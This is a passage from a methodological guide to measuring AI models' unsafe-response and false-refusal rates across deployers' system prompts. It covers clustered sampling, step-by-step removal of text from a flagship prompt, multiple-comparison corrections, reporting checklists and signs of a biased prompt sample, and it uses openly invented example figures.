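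The loss is large because the average over all files depends mainly on two companies. If the tester averages each vendor's files first and gives every vendor equal weight, the effective number rises to at most about 96 with a ρ of 0.5. The result then describes the average vendor instead of the average file, which is often closer to what the tester wants. Drawing only two or three files per vendor has nearly the same effect and requires much less testing.

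Public code has clusters too, though probably smaller ones. The GitHub search by Basmov and colleagues returned files from 51,393 projects, with an average of fewer than two files per project. But developers copy prompts from one another, and the researchers found 8,169 groups of identical prompts. These copies add little information about how prompts differ.

A test that sends 600 requests to each of 20 system prompts produces 12,000 responses, but its evidence about how deployments differ comes from only 20 prompts. If the deployments' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the average can't fall below 5 / √20, or about 1.1 points, however many requests the tester sends per prompt. Halving that minimum takes 80 prompts.

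Ignoring clusters can make a result look far more precise than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when calculated as if the questions were independent, and 1.34 points when calculated by passage. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. For a prompt sample, that means reporting the number of vendors or authors as well as the number of prompts.

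A small pilot can show whether to spend the budget on more prompts, requests or judges. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, ran one with 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the three judge models accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. The wordings all had the same meaning, so their small share of the variance doesn't show that deployers' system prompts are unimportant. To measure the effect of those prompts, a tester would have to run a new pilot with prompts from several deployers.

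### Shortening a flagship prompt step by step

Suppose the grouped test finds a rate of 2 per cent under a flagship prompt and 8 per cent under small deployers' prompts. The prompts differ in so many ways that the tester can't tell from these rates what caused the gap. To investigate, the tester can remove one kind of text at a time from the flagship prompt and send the same requests under each version.

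1. Start with the full prompt.
2. Remove the safety text.
3. Remove the tool text as well, and disconnect the tools that it describes.
4. Remove the remaining precise rules, for example on formatting and memory, and leave only a general description of the assistant's role.

With a typical leaked Claude prompt, the second version would be almost as long as the first, while the third version would have only about a third of the original words. This helps separate the effect of the safety rules from the effect of length. The keyword program that Patsakis and colleagues used can do a first sort of the text, but a person should check every paragraph because a safety rule may appear in the instructions for a search tool.

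The figures below are invented, for a test with 600 harmful requests.

| Version | Unsafe-response rate | Change from previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 2.0% | |
| Safety text removed | 5.0% | +3.0 points |
| Tool text also removed | 4.5% | −0.5 points |
| Precise rules also removed | 6.0% | +1.5 points |

The tester should compare the versions request by request. Suppose that removing the safety text changes 24 responses from safe to unsafe and 6 from unsafe to safe. The net change is 18 responses, or 3 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the last step changes 16 responses from safe to unsafe and 7 from unsafe to safe, the increase of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

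Making several comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends accounting for both the pairing of questions and the number of comparisons. With a simple correction for three comparisons, a change must be about 2.4 standard errors, instead of 2, to count as significant. In the example, only removing the safety text produces a change that large.

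*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two other precautions that would help here. One is a null test, which compares two samples taken under the same condition. If two runs with the full prompt differ by a point, a one-point change after an edit is weak evidence that the edit had an effect. The other is to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as no meaningful change. Otherwise a tester may conclude that tool text has no effect when the test was too small to detect one.

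The order of removal can change the result, so the tester should also add the safety text back to the shortest version. The tester can also replace the safety text with one vague sentence, such as "Be careful with harmful requests", to show how much the precise wording of the safety rules contributes. As a control, the tester can keep the safety text and remove the same number of words from the formatting instructions instead. If this raises the unsafe-response rate as much as removing the safety text did, the earlier increase may not be due to the content of the safety rules.

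The published and leaked versions of the same Claude prompt provide a ready-made comparison, but a cruder one because they differ in more than tool text. Patsakis and colleagues do not settle whether such differences in text change a model's behaviour.

Shortened flagship prompts can help to explain a difference, but they can't replace prompts from small deployers. In the example, the rate is 6 per cent for the shortest version and 8 per cent for the authentic small prompts. The two-point difference may come from things that no flagship prompt contained and that deleting text can't add, such as a persona like Sophia, contradictory instructions, or an order to assure customers that every repair will be ready on time. Nobody deploys the shortened versions, so they have no weight in any target population and shouldn't count towards the overall rate.

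### Reporting the result

ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from the Canadian government's industry department, asks evaluators to disclose the purpose of a test, the context of use, the system prompts, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) adds that evaluators should state what they excluded and record each change they make to a test as they refine it. The network's guidance is mainly for capability tests and leaves refusal tests out of its scope, but both recommendations are equally useful for prompt samples. A report on a test of this kind should include:

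1. The model version, the settings, the connected tools and any safeguards outside the system prompt.
2. The target population, the groups and their weights, with the reasons for the weights.
3. The source and date of every prompt, and whether it was published, leaked, found in public code or supplied by the deployer.
4. Every edit, including how the tester filled empty slots.
5. The number of prompts and of vendors or authors in each group.
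6. The unsafe-response rate and false-refusal rate of each group, with margins of error.
7. The worst group.
8. The uncovered share, and the range of overall rates that it allows.
9. The judge, its instructions and how often people checked its verdicts.
10. The tester's relationship with the model's vendor and with any deployer in the sample.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes a choice between one result for a fixed mixture of groups and a separate guarantee for each group. Readers can audit the separate guarantees and apply their own weights to them, but these guarantees need more data, so the tester should choose before the test.

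A group's average can also hide differences within the group. Suppose the small assistants, which have an average rate of 8 per cent, include companion apps. The companion apps make up 10 per cent of the target population and have a rate of 20 per cent, while the other small assistants make up 40 per cent and have a rate of 5 per cent. The 8 per cent average would mislead anyone planning a companion app.

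The worst group in a test is often a small one, partly because small samples produce extreme results by chance. Kawano and colleagues reduce this problem by moving each group's estimate towards the value expected from the other groups, and they move imprecise estimates furthest. In a simple version,

adjusted rate = γ × group's rate + (1 − γ) × average rate

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance of the true rates between groups and d is the variance of the group's estimate. Suppose the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the companion apps' rate of 20 per cent has a standard error of 4. Then γ is 36 / (36 + 16), or about 0.69. If the average over the groups is 6 per cent, the adjusted rate is about 15.7 per cent. The adjustment can also make a truly dangerous group look safer, so the report should give both figures.

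The report should also state whether a margin of error applies to the tested prompts or to the population they came from. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of test questions from its expected score on all similar questions, which has a wider margin. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on all similar questions. Likewise, a result for 60 particular prompts is more certain than one for the thousands of deployments they represent.

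ISED Canada advises withholding details that could help someone misuse a model. A list of the live products in which a model gives the most dangerous answers would do that, so testers should tell the deployers privately and not name them in the report.

### Correcting a claim and spotting a bad sample

Here is an invented claim of the kind that a press release might contain:

> In tests with real-world system prompts, Model X gave unsafe responses to only 2 per cent of harmful requests, so businesses can deploy it with confidence.

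The prompts may well have been real, but they all came from flagship products, and most businesses will write their own. With the figures from the examples above, a supported version would be:

> Model X gave unsafe responses to 2 per cent of 600 harmful requests under the leaked prompts of three flagship products, captured in September 2026. The rate was 8 per cent under 60 unedited prompts from small public-facing assistants, chosen at random from public code. Companion apps had the highest rate of any group, at 20 per cent. We estimate that the tested groups receive 80 per cent of harmful requests to the model. We had no prompts from the remaining deployments, so the overall rate could be from 4.6 to 24.6 per cent, before accounting for sampling error.

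The second version is much less useful for selling the model, but a business can use it to find the group closest to its own product and see what was left out.

Even without access to the data, a reader can look for signs of a bad sample:

- One or two vendors supplied most of the prompts.
- The report describes the prompts as "realistic" or "real-world" but doesn't name a source or date.
- Every prompt is long, grammatical and consistent.
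- The tester wrote the short prompts, or had a language model write or tidy them.
- The report gives the number of responses but not the number of prompts.
- The tester chose the weights after seeing the results.
- There is one overall rate, with no group results.
- The claim covers "deployments" in general, and the report doesn't mention any that it missed.
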